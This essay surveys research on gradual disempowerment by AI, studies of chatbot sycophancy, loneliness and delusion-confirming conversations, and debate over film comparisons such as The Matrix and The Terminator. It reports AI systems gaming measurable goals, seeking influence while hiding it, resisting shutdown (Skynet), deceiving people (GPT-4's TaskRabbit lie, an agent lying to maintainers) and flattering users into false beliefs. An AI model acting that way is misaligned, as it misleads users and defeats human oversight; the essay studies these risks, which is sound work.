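People would choose to enter one of Yampolskiy's universes, but they could also lose control of the real world without choosing to, if AI gradually took over their work and decisions. Most might live as comfortably as the citizens of *Brave New World*, although nobody would have planned it. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment, and it is the main alternative in AI safety to the sudden takeover scenario.

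### Getting what you can measure

Christiano (2019) gave an early version of the argument in *What failure looks like*. He thought the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its makers, was probably wrong. His own account starts from the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. If he wanted Bob to vote for Alice, he could try many messages and keep the ones that worked. But if he wanted to help Bob decide whether Alice would make society more like the one Bob hopes for, trial and error wouldn't work, because he would have no quick way to measure whether he had succeeded.

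Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to help companies, police forces and governments improve their figures much more than the things those figures stand for. A police force might bring complaints down by suppressing them and giving people a false sense of security. Investors might try to do good with their growing profits, while advisers manipulated them into thinking they had succeeded. It would be like the AI that faked the satisfaction survey, except that millions of systems would be doing it and none would be in charge.

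In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", people could cope for a while by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. But that job would also become too complicated for them, and they would hand it to AI systems with easily measured goals of their own. Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everybody agreed things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a time, and clever people would argue about whether any of it was worse than ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that slowed down would fall behind the others.

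The second part of *What failure looks like*, "going out with a bang", describes some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while that helps them gain influence, and stop once people could no longer recover from a widespread breakdown. Christiano expected the slow first part, the whimper, to lead to the bang, and later added that the whimper might look quite short to an onlooker. He concentrated on it because he thought it was the last time anyone could have changed the outcome.

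### Why institutions look after people

The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) holds even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks, so it doesn't require AIs that seek influence. Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. Voting, consumer choice and strikes help, but they think it matters more that none of these institutions can run without people. The importance of this dependence is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

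People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want money, and customers earn most of theirs by doing useful work. Pay for labour has been about 60% of the United States' economic output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI can do the work more cheaply, companies that keep their human staff will lose business to companies that don't. Training a person takes years, but companies can copy an AI in almost no time and don't have to pay it a minimum wage. People will also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes them easier to replace. As they lose income from work, they have less money to spend and so less influence over what the economy produces.

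People might not notice the change at first. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise for a while because people are still needed for tasks AI can't do, then collapse before AI can do everything.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is partly why governments built schools and extended the vote. They point to rentier states, which rely on oil or similar income instead of taxes and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. If, for example, workers pay 80% of a government's revenue, a strike by half of them costs it 40%. If AI companies pay 95% and workers only 5%, the same strike costs it 2.5%, and the government can hold out longer than the strikers. Governments also depend on police and soldiers who can refuse orders, which automated replacements might not do.

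The paper also makes a less familiar argument about culture. It treats ideas and customs as competing to spread, as genes do. An idea that badly harmed the people who held it tended to die out with them, which limited how harmful a culture could become. AI systems that write, recommend and increasingly read cultural material could keep an idea going without human believers. They can also supply what people find hard to get from each other. The paper notes that the average person lacks "easy access to limitless affection, patience, and understanding", and AI companions already offer all three.

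Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on these institutions to keep each other in check would only move the problem. If the state taxed the AI companies and paid everybody an income, people would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them. If the state protected them from manipulative media, it would gain power over what they could read and say. Meanwhile, companies that had grown rich from AI could use the money to influence politicians and public opinion, and so remove obstacles to growing richer.

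The outcome could be fairly mild. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have more ways to make and share their art than ever but little influence over the countries around them. In the worse version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and food becomes expensive while drugs and virtual worlds full of AI characters stay cheap. They liken people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. The comparison fits *The Matrix* better than their own scenario, in which nobody needs people the way a farmer needs cattle.

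They admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. They suggest at least measuring it, for example by tracking AI's share of economic output and how many major company decisions AI systems make.

Much of the argument depends on competition being stronger than people's ability to agree on limits. If AI systems obeyed their owners and most people owned a share of them, people could in principle tell the systems to leave humans in charge. But the paper argues that owners who insisted on checking everything would lose to owners who didn't.

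### Would people put up with it?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička doesn't think so. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he examines the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. He welcomes their focus on society, but complains that in both scenarios society hardly reacts and every feedback loop makes matters worse.

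Jedlička describes several ways in which people could change the course of events. They act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is accurate, just as customers can ruin a sound bank by believing it is about to fail. They also organise, as when English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the people whose jobs are now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were. He also doubts that everyone would lose influence together, because countries differ. The European Union regulates more strictly than the United States, and China's government tightly controls both AI and public debate.

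Jedlička also points to psychological reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat. Some people who grow up with AI carers may love them, and others may rebel against them as teenagers rebel against parents. He imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals". His "social singularity" is the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development, perhaps before the technology arrives. A prediction of disempowerment could then lead people to prevent it.

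The history he cites supports his argument less than he needs it to. The Luddites lost, and he concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. He also accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the people it targeted, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before anyone revolted.

Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and revolutions often succeed because soldiers won't shoot. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove these sources of power, so the success of past resistance is weak evidence that people whose work nobody needs could resist. This suggests that people who are going to resist should do so early.

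The older works partly anticipated the objection. Christiano expected popular demands for reform but thought they would be badly aimed, and Kulveit and colleagues expected AI surveillance to predict and stop unrest. Jedlička is right that both works treat conflict only briefly. Neither gives much reason why France and China should reach the same outcome, except that countries which hold back will fall behind. His criticism makes a smooth slide into passivity look unlikely, but people could still become passive after a rougher transition that included strikes and bans.

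### What flattery does to people's judgement

These scenarios are forecasts, but researchers can already study how people behave with existing AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in total.

Some of these users turn to AI for personal matters as well as work. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had serious conversations with AI instead of people, and nearly half of adults under 30 had asked it for relationship advice. Cheng and colleagues examined the quality of the advice, looking in particular for sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users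 at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

They first tested 11 AI models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On average, the models approved of what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 posts in which the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

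Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested whether this approval had any effect. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, people spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other. Everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends. The table shows the average rating after approval minus the average rating after disapproval.

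| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply said to be from a human or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect was smallest when the quarrel was real, but it didn't go away. Neither a friendly tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply changed people's judgement, so a label saying "written by AI" would probably not help much. People also rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. Some described the flattering models as "objective" or "honest".

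The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The figures in the table therefore show the difference between being praised and being told off, and some of that difference may come from being told off. The participants were all Americans, and the experiments measured their intentions just after a single conversation, using models that companies have since replaced.

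A later project followed people for longer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people in total. In one, the researchers randomly assigned people to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI talked to it every other day for three weeks. The main result, given in the title, is more worrying than a single piece of bad advice because a friend who sometimes disagrees may start to seem like hard work.

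People follow some of the advice an AI gives them, but not all of it. *Tailored to you* (2026) reviews earlier research in which people said they had followed an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. It also describes an experiment in which few people took moral advice from an AI that justified it badly.

### Loneliness and dependence

People might also be passive if they preferred chatbots to each other. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest early trial of this, by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal,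 impersonal or a free choice), which made nine groups.

By the end, people were slightly less lonely on average but spent slightly less time with other people. The changes were only about 0.02, on scales of 1 to 4 and 0 to 5 respectively. Every group used a chatbot, so the season could have caused both changes. Using either voice was associated with slightly less loneliness and dependence than using text, but this advantage faded among people who used the voices for longer. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot.

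People worried about the finding that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to spend beyond the required five minutes, so the extra use may not have caused these changes. Somebody whose marriage is breaking up, for example, might feel lonelier and also talk to a chatbot more. Most participants were not heavy users. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than required, and after the first week their dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale where 1 is the lowest possible score.

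Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days with people who played word games instead. The researchers found no overall difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. During the first two weeks, the chatbot users reported a growing wish to see other people.

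Other results are favourable. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that talking to an AI companion temporarily relieves loneliness, apparently because people feel heard. It worked better than watching YouTube or keeping a diary, and about as well as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, students who used an AI companion designed for wellbeing felt better by the end than students without it. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen student reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly first, which may have given them an advantage.

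A stranger is a low standard for judging a companion, and the favourable studies mostly cover hours or weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) looks at sustained use and links it to lower wellbeing, because people with AI companions have less contact with humans. The evidence fits a fairly ordinary pattern in which light use does no harm and may help, while heavy use is associated with unhappiness. Researchers still disagree about how much of the unhappiness came before the heavy use. None of the trials found anything like a population losing interest in human company.

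### When a chatbot confirms a delusion

Average effects can hide rare but serious ones. To look for these, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025 for their paper *Who's in Charge?*. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote it, and two of their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

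By their definition, a conversation disempowers someone if it leaves them holding false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a sailor who has GPS and can no longer steer by the stars isn't disempowered. The researchers couldn't see into users' lives, so they mainly measured a conversation's potential to do these things. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read and graded the conversations.

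About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and about 1 in 2,100 showed signs that the user had actually come to believe something false. In about 1 in 5,600, users seemed to have acted against their own values, usually by sending a message that Claude had written for them. Some regretted it immediately, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, but these would be hard to spot because people don't usually announce that their values have changed.

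In some of the worst conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were following them, and Claude agreed, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In others it agreed that the user was a prophet or a god. Some users ended relationships, moved house or confronted the supposed conspirators, and most of them kept their beliefs afterward. Claude rarely invented these ideas. Users generally brought a suspicion, asked Claude to confirm it, and returned with a bigger suspicion after it did.

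These rates are low partly because about 40% of Claude's use is for programming, which rarely causes such problems. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, so a chatbot that people use mainly for personal matters could have a much higher overall rate. If the world's chatbots resembled Claude and had 100 million conversations a day, even 0.048% would be 48,000 conversations a day.

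The figures could be too low or too high. Someone who acts on a delusion may never come back to tell the chatbot, so the researchers think they have probably undercounted harm. But grading mistakes could also inflate such small numbers. If the grader wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 5,000 as severe, that would account for about a quarter of the 0.076%. The grader was within one level of severity of human graders more than 95% of the time, but a one-level error is enough to turn a "moderate" case into a "severe" one.

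Two of the findings support Christiano's worry about easily measured goals. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people prefer also sometimes favoured the more disempowering answer, although it was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. The share of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the cause may only be a change in who sent in ratings.

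### Harari's world of illusions

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has made the best-known claim that AI could do to people what the machines do in *The Matrix*. In a 2023 New York Times essay with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two critics of the technology industry, he argued that real AI could do it with language, whereas the film's machines have to plug cables into people's brains. People know most of the world through news, laws, scriptures and stories, so a machine that had mastered language could surround them with illusions. The same year, in The Economist, he compared this to Plato's cave and Descartes's demon, and warned that people might not notice it happening.

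Harari often illustrates AI's power to manipulate with a story about GPT-4, which couldn't solve a visual puzzle designed to keep out robots. It hired a human through TaskRabbit and told him that it had poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* reports, based on the transcripts, that researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it a false name and a credit card, and reminded it what it was doing when it lost track. The story is weaker than Harari makes it sound, but GPT-4 did invent the bad eyesight, and the worker believed it. The agent that lied to software maintainers during a British test in 2026 is better evidence that AI can deceive people.

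Harari seems to be right that words are enough. The people who moved house to escape imaginary spies did so because of text on a screen, and the people in Cheng's experiments were just as affected when they knew an AI had written the reply. But so far these illusions don't surround anyone the way he describes. They are rare, and each is made to fit one user. In *The Matrix* everybody shares the same false world, so the captives confirm it for one another. Someone whose chatbot agrees that he is a prophet may still have a sister who tells him he isn't. This is one reason it matters whether heavy users withdraw from other people, who could otherwise contradict the chatbot.

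The same ability can also weaken false beliefs. In an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, published in Science in 2024, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI that the researchers had told to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. AI can evidently change people's minds in either direction, depending on the instructions it is given.

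None of these studies can test the larger part of Harari's claim, which is about a future where AI writes most of what people read and watch. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar forecast about culture. Such a change would be harder to detect than a delusion, because the sister would be reading the same things.

### Who would want people to be passive?

A company that sells subscriptions or advertising wants people to come back. If they come back more often when a chatbot agrees with them, and developers train the chatbot partly on users' approval, it will learn to agree with them even if nobody at the company wants that. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little commercial reason to stop this sycophancy, and recommend that regulators require tests for it before a model's release.

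This isn't a plan to pacify anyone, and it often has the opposite effect. People who thought they were being followed confronted their neighbours. People who were told they were right became less willing to apologise. A user who is feuding with the neighbours and wants advice every evening is a better customer than one who has settled the dispute and stopped asking. Companies do benefit from some kinds of docility, such as not cancelling a subscription or not voting for stricter regulation, but they have no particular use for a calm population.

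AI companies also have reasons to prefer honest products. A business that pays for an AI to check its accounts wants it to report errors, not flatter. Anthropic published the unflattering study of its own chatbot, and OpenAI helped to run the trial that linked heavy use of ChatGPT to loneliness. That doesn't prove either company will give up users to fix the problem, but it is evidence against a conspiracy to make people passive.

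The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has suggested in an article that people who imagine an AI pursuing a single goal at any cost are describing a large corporation. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she loves the article. She thinks the everyday dangers are that AI fills the world with false information and that people trust it with things they shouldn't. Both could happen while humans remain in charge.

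Governments have a clearer motive. A ruler who fears an uprising has the same reason as the machines in *The Matrix* to keep people quiet, and AI could help by watching everyone, predicting protests and stopping them early. A government could combine this with a basic income and plenty of entertainment. It wouldn't need a simulated world. People would know who ruled them, though they might not know how much their rulers relied on AI.

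If companies or governments benefit from people's passivity, the closest parallel to the Matrix is that somebody has a use for people. Their attention, subscriptions and votes are valuable, whereas the film's use of humans as batteries makes no physical sense. The simulated world has only a partial counterpart, in flattery for some users and delusions for a few. These users know that they are talking to a machine, but may not know that it is telling them what they want to hear. Machines don't rule at first, but Christiano and Kulveit expect that to change gradually, because executives and officials would be getting their advice from AI too.

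The commercial motive might not last. A company earns money from people's attention only if they, or somebody else, can pay for what it sells, and most people's money comes from wages. If AI took over most paid work, companies would earn little from entertaining the former workers, who would then have to rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

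## Have films shaped what people fear from AI, and do film comparisons help?

Most people saw AI in films long before they used a chatbot. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of people said they had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Seeing these films has probably affected what people fear, but the effect is hard to measure. Researchers who worry about AI disagree about whether to compare the danger to a well-known film.

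### What do people expect to go wrong?

In opinion polls, people mostly worry about fairly ordinary harms. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that the main concerns about AI in general were lost jobs, lost privacy and loss of control. In a survey of eight countries, 53% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created. Fewer people feared a catastrophe. In an American survey that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019, 34% thought high-level AI might be harmful, including 12% who feared a catastrophic outcome.

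Both of those surveys predate ChatGPT, as does a British one from 2019, in which Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal asked people about eight common stories about AI. These were the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in fiction and nonfiction. Most of the eight, including at least one of the hopes, caused more concern than excitement.

Later surveys have included direct questions about extinction. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 and collected earlier results for comparison. They asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war, and how probable it was that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

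| Date | People asked | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Probability | Median 5% |
| July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | Priority | 70% agreed |
| 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | Priority | About 40% agreed |
| March 2026 | 89 people, before the talk | Priority | 93% agreed |
| March 2026 | The same 89 people | Probability | Median between 40 and 60% |

The 2026 audience was not typical of the public, since its members had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their version of the probability question, they also had to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. The poll of voters is a better guide to public opinion, but it doesn't show that voters expect extinction, since someone who put the chance at 1% might reasonably agree that the risk deserves priority.

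None of these answers shows how many people expect a future like the one in The Matrix. Billions of people living in pods would count as permanent disempowerment, so someone who expected that could give the same probability as someone who expected extinction. Pollsters seem to have asked little about very advanced AI of any kind. Biały and colleagues were surprised to find that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, was "almost absent" from the studies they reviewed.

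### Do films cause these fears?

In a March 2020 poll of 1,900 Americans, 67% of people who often watched science fiction wanted more work on developing AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch it, according to the University of Delaware. This is the opposite of what one might expect if films made people afraid of AI. But it doesn't show that the films made viewers more supportive of AI, because people who already like technology probably watch more science fiction.

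Following the same people over time gives slightly better evidence. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) did this with the panel from the Delaware poll in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. Reading or watching technology news predicted how people's support for AI changed. Watching science fiction predicted a change only in combination with other influences.

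Experiments can separate the effect of films from the tastes of the people who watch them, and two have come close to doing this for fears of AI. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe theirs on the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. Half of the sample first answered questions about which science fiction films and series they had seen, as a reminder of fictional killer robots. Carpenter and Young also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made a difference. Neither the reminder nor the name had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. The small minority who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially after the reminder.

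The other experiment, which Bingaman and colleagues published in 2021, combined pictures with text. Some people saw menacing machines, such as Skynet from the *Terminator* films, and others saw friendly helper robots. The text presented AI either as progress or as a danger that people might not be able to contain. Support for AI was lowest among people who got the menacing pictures with the alarming text, and highest among those who got the friendly pictures with the hopeful text. A picture of Skynet may therefore strengthen a written warning that accompanies it.

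Neither experiment showed anyone a film and then asked what they expected AI to do. Even an experiment that did so would measure only the effect of one more film, because most adults have already seen several films about AI and the rest know the plots. A comparison group unfamiliar with these stories would be hard to find.

It is easier to show that arguments change people's minds. During the Harvard event, which lasted about an hour and included a conversation in which Kestin put objections to Soares, the median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although they answered anonymously.

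Kestin and Soares found that newcomers, who had heard little of the argument, arrived with estimates about as high as everyone else's. The newcomers must have got those estimates from somewhere else, possibly from films, the news or the title of the book, but Kestin and Soares didn't ask about films.

### What films help people imagine

Films may have more influence on what people can imagine than on what they expect. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or engineering, half before the release of ChatGPT and half in 2024 and 2025. Each student described a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and separately said what they thought would happen.

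The students found bad futures easy to describe. One student's whole answer was "Like the Matrix!" Others described robot dictatorships or a civil war between humans and robots, and many mentioned *The Terminator*. Their descriptions of good futures tended to be short and vague, and often resembled a present-day smart home with better gadgets. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without a prompt. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight others said science fiction hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight had brought it up themselves.

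Hardly any of the students treated the films as forecasts. Two thought science fiction was highly realistic and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Most of the others thought it exaggerated real problems, and generally put futures as bad as those in the films 100 to 200 years away. A few disliked the gloom so much that they became more positive about AI. Students in the later group relied less on films because they had used AI themselves, and they talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions.

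Asking students about robots a century from now probably leads them to draw on science fiction, and 60 students in one city can't represent the public. Still, the same students described both the good and bad futures, which makes the difference between them striking. Vicsek and Pinter think that people who can't picture a good future will find it harder to work towards one. They mention a contest in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, asked for stories about a plausible and pleasant 2045.

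People who work on AI also use films to describe their hopes and fears. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million tweets, and interviewed 44 AI professionals. One hoped that people would be like Captain Kirk in *Star Trek*, who gives the computer orders, and feared they would be like the helpless humans in *WALL-E*. Anthis and colleagues suggest that decades of films have made people think of AI as an advanced, humanlike machine. That is plausible, but the study describes how people talk about AI and doesn't test whether they learned to talk that way from films.

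### The case against film comparisons

In 2018, Yudkowsky said that people on all sides of the debate were annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article about AI risk. He had explained why in 2007 in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He wrote that when advanced AI came up, people asked more than half the time if he meant something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

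Yudkowsky's main objection is that a novelist has to pick one outcome, while a forecaster can spread probability over many and admit to not knowing. To show this, he wrote a scene in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. A film combines dozens of such choices into one plot, and the plot's short name makes them seem like a single idea.

He also makes the point using bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Suppose the Matrix is one of 2<sup>100</sup> possible futures. It would take 98 bits of evidence to narrow them down to four, but only two more to settle on one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to find a future worth asking about, and someone who starts by asking whether AIs will put us into capsules has skipped that step.

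Yudkowsky thinks people use a film's plot as if it were a historical case from another planet much like ours, even though they don't believe the film. Nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. He once caught himself treating fiction this way. Somebody had cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that he was arguing about a fictional person.

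Part of the essay is less convincing now because it relies on experiments in which glimpsing one word appeared to shift people's judgements. Many experiments of that kind later failed when other psychologists repeated them, and Carpenter and Young's reminder of killer robots also had no overall effect. But the objection to starting from a single plot doesn't depend on those experiments, and the students in Budapest are some evidence for it.

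In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, the philosophers Agar and Vilaça (2025) compare Skynet to the Siberian tiger, which gets far more attention from supporters of conservation than the sandy blind mole-rat, although both are endangered. They call Skynet a "charismatic" threat, unlike climate change. Drawing on the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a finite pool of worry, they argue that fear of Skynet leaves less worry for everything else.

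Agar and Vilaça distinguish worry that grows because of new evidence from worry that grows for other reasons, such as a good film. For example, the television series *The Last of Us* made many people wonder whether a fungus could wipe out humanity, although it gave them no new evidence about fungi. Agar and Vilaça accept that a film can also correct a mistake. *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) shows an ice age that arrives absurdly fast, but it may have brought people's concern about the climate closer to what the evidence justified.

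This distinction is useful, but it can't show that people worry too much about AI. To show that, Agar and Vilaça would need to estimate the actual risk, which they say they don't do. The polls also give little sign that fear of Skynet has displaced other worries, since people mention jobs and privacy at least as readily. And some of the worry that has arisen since they wrote is based on evidence rather than films, which is the kind they approve of. They described a dangerous AI as vastly different from the models that were writing students' essays, but in 2026, AI agents built on such models broke into the computer systems of real organisations.

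### The case for *The Terminator*

A writer who uses the name skluug argued in a 2022 essay that AI risk is like *The Terminator* and that experts should stop denying it. Skluug was responding to Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk. She had said on a podcast that science fiction about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged the field by making it sound ridiculous.

Skluug points out that Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films, doesn't hate anyone. In the first film, it decides that all people are a threat, including those on its own side. In the second, its operators panic at how fast it is learning and try to switch it off, and it fires its missiles to stop them, which is a case of instrumental convergence. Skluug suspects that people who complain about hateful robots are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which Agent Smith calls humanity a plague.

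Skluug is right about Skynet, which makes *The Matrix* a worse comparison than *The Terminator*. Even in *The Matrix*, the hatred is mainly Smith's, and he hides it from the other agents.

Some of the researchers' own scenarios also resemble *The Terminator*. The journalist Dylan Matthews used Christiano's *What failure looks like* to argue that an AI disaster would be creepier than the film and quite unlike it. Christiano replied that the article had misunderstood the second part of his scenario, in which AI systems seek influence. He had meant this influence to include control of the military, and said this part "really is more like Terminator".

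The Terminator leaves out superintelligence, since Skynet never does anything very clever. Skluug replies that the real danger would then be "worse than Terminator", which is a strange reason to tell people not to worry about the comparison.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias, who had interviewed Piper on that podcast, took up the argument in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He concedes that most of the screen time goes to Arnold Schwarzenegger fighting people, which has nothing to do with AI risk. The relevant part is the nuclear attack, which happens before the fighting and mostly offscreen. He also likes the third film's view of politics. The heroes of the second film destroy the laboratory that would have built Skynet, but in the third they learn that they only delayed it, because competing armies kept doing the research. Yglesias thinks governments face roughly this problem,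 and that a ban in one country wouldn't solve it.

He adds that most people will never read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but many will talk about a film. When somebody asks if AI safety is about *The Terminator*, he advises answering "Basically!" and then explaining that nobody is worried about androids with shotguns.

Both writers hope films could do for AI what they may have done for asteroids. Skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that a comet struck Jupiter, two films about impacts on Earth followed, and politicians of both parties supported a search for dangerous asteroids. The films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, came out in 1998, four years after the comet, so people had already watched a real collision. The solution was also fairly simple, since astronomers knew how to look for asteroids and needed money to do it. Nobody has an equivalent search for misaligned AI. Ord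 was not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

### Who is the comparison for?

Several readers of skluug's essay replied that whether a film comparison helps depends on the listener. Engineers and policy staff often have to decide quickly whether an idea deserves their time, and many are already sceptical of AI risk. If the idea sounds like a film, they may assume the speaker got it from one. For other listeners, the comparison may help by making an abstract danger feel real.

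Some readers worried that film comparisons would lead to bad policies, such as restricting military robots while ignoring software. A person who pictures androids may conclude that only AI with a robot body is dangerous, and may also expect a war that humans could win. But another reader, who had often repeated the usual complaints about *The Terminator*, finally watched the second film and was embarrassed to find that Skynet was close to what researchers feared.

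A vivid warning can also have the wrong effect on people who do take it seriously. Anthis and colleagues suggest that when someone says superintelligence is coming and governments should therefore regulate it, investors may remember only that superintelligence is coming. They give the example of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has credited Yudkowsky with a critical role in the decision to start the company, even though Yudkowsky had been trying to slow AI down.

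These are mostly anecdotes and guesses. The closest thing to a test is Carpenter and Young's experiment, in which the phrase "killer robots" neither helped nor hurt the campaign against autonomous weapons. If the same is true of *The Terminator* and AI risk, both sides have been arguing about something that has little effect on the general public. It could still affect engineers and officials, whom the experiment didn't study separately.

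### Is the fear of AI just learned from fiction?

Sceptics go further and use the films to dismiss the danger itself. Slow Boring quotes a BBC article that compares *The Terminator* to *Jaws*, which gave many people an unjustified fear of sharks. A Facebook researcher told the BBC that an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was "not going to happen". The cryptographer Matthew Green has described part of the AI-safety community as people who "saw Terminator too many times".

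Fiction had some influence on the people who first worried about AI. When Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, he referred his audience to a novel, Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Drezner argues that experts still turn to fiction for examples because history contains very few cases of a new technology threatening everyone. He is surprised that they don't do so more often.

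But where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Someone might learn to fear sharks from *Jaws* and asteroids from *Deep Impact*. The fear of sharks is exaggerated, since records of attacks show that they kill only a handful of people in a typical year. Asteroids are a real but rare danger, and craters show that they have hit the Earth before.

If a film would have frightened someone whether or not the danger was real, that person's fear is no evidence of danger. A poll showing that millions of people expect a robot uprising would therefore be very weak evidence that one is likely. Likewise, people's confidence that there is no danger is not evidence of safety if it comes from the idea sounding like a film. Vicsek and Pinter warn that real problems may be easier to dismiss if they resemble science fiction.

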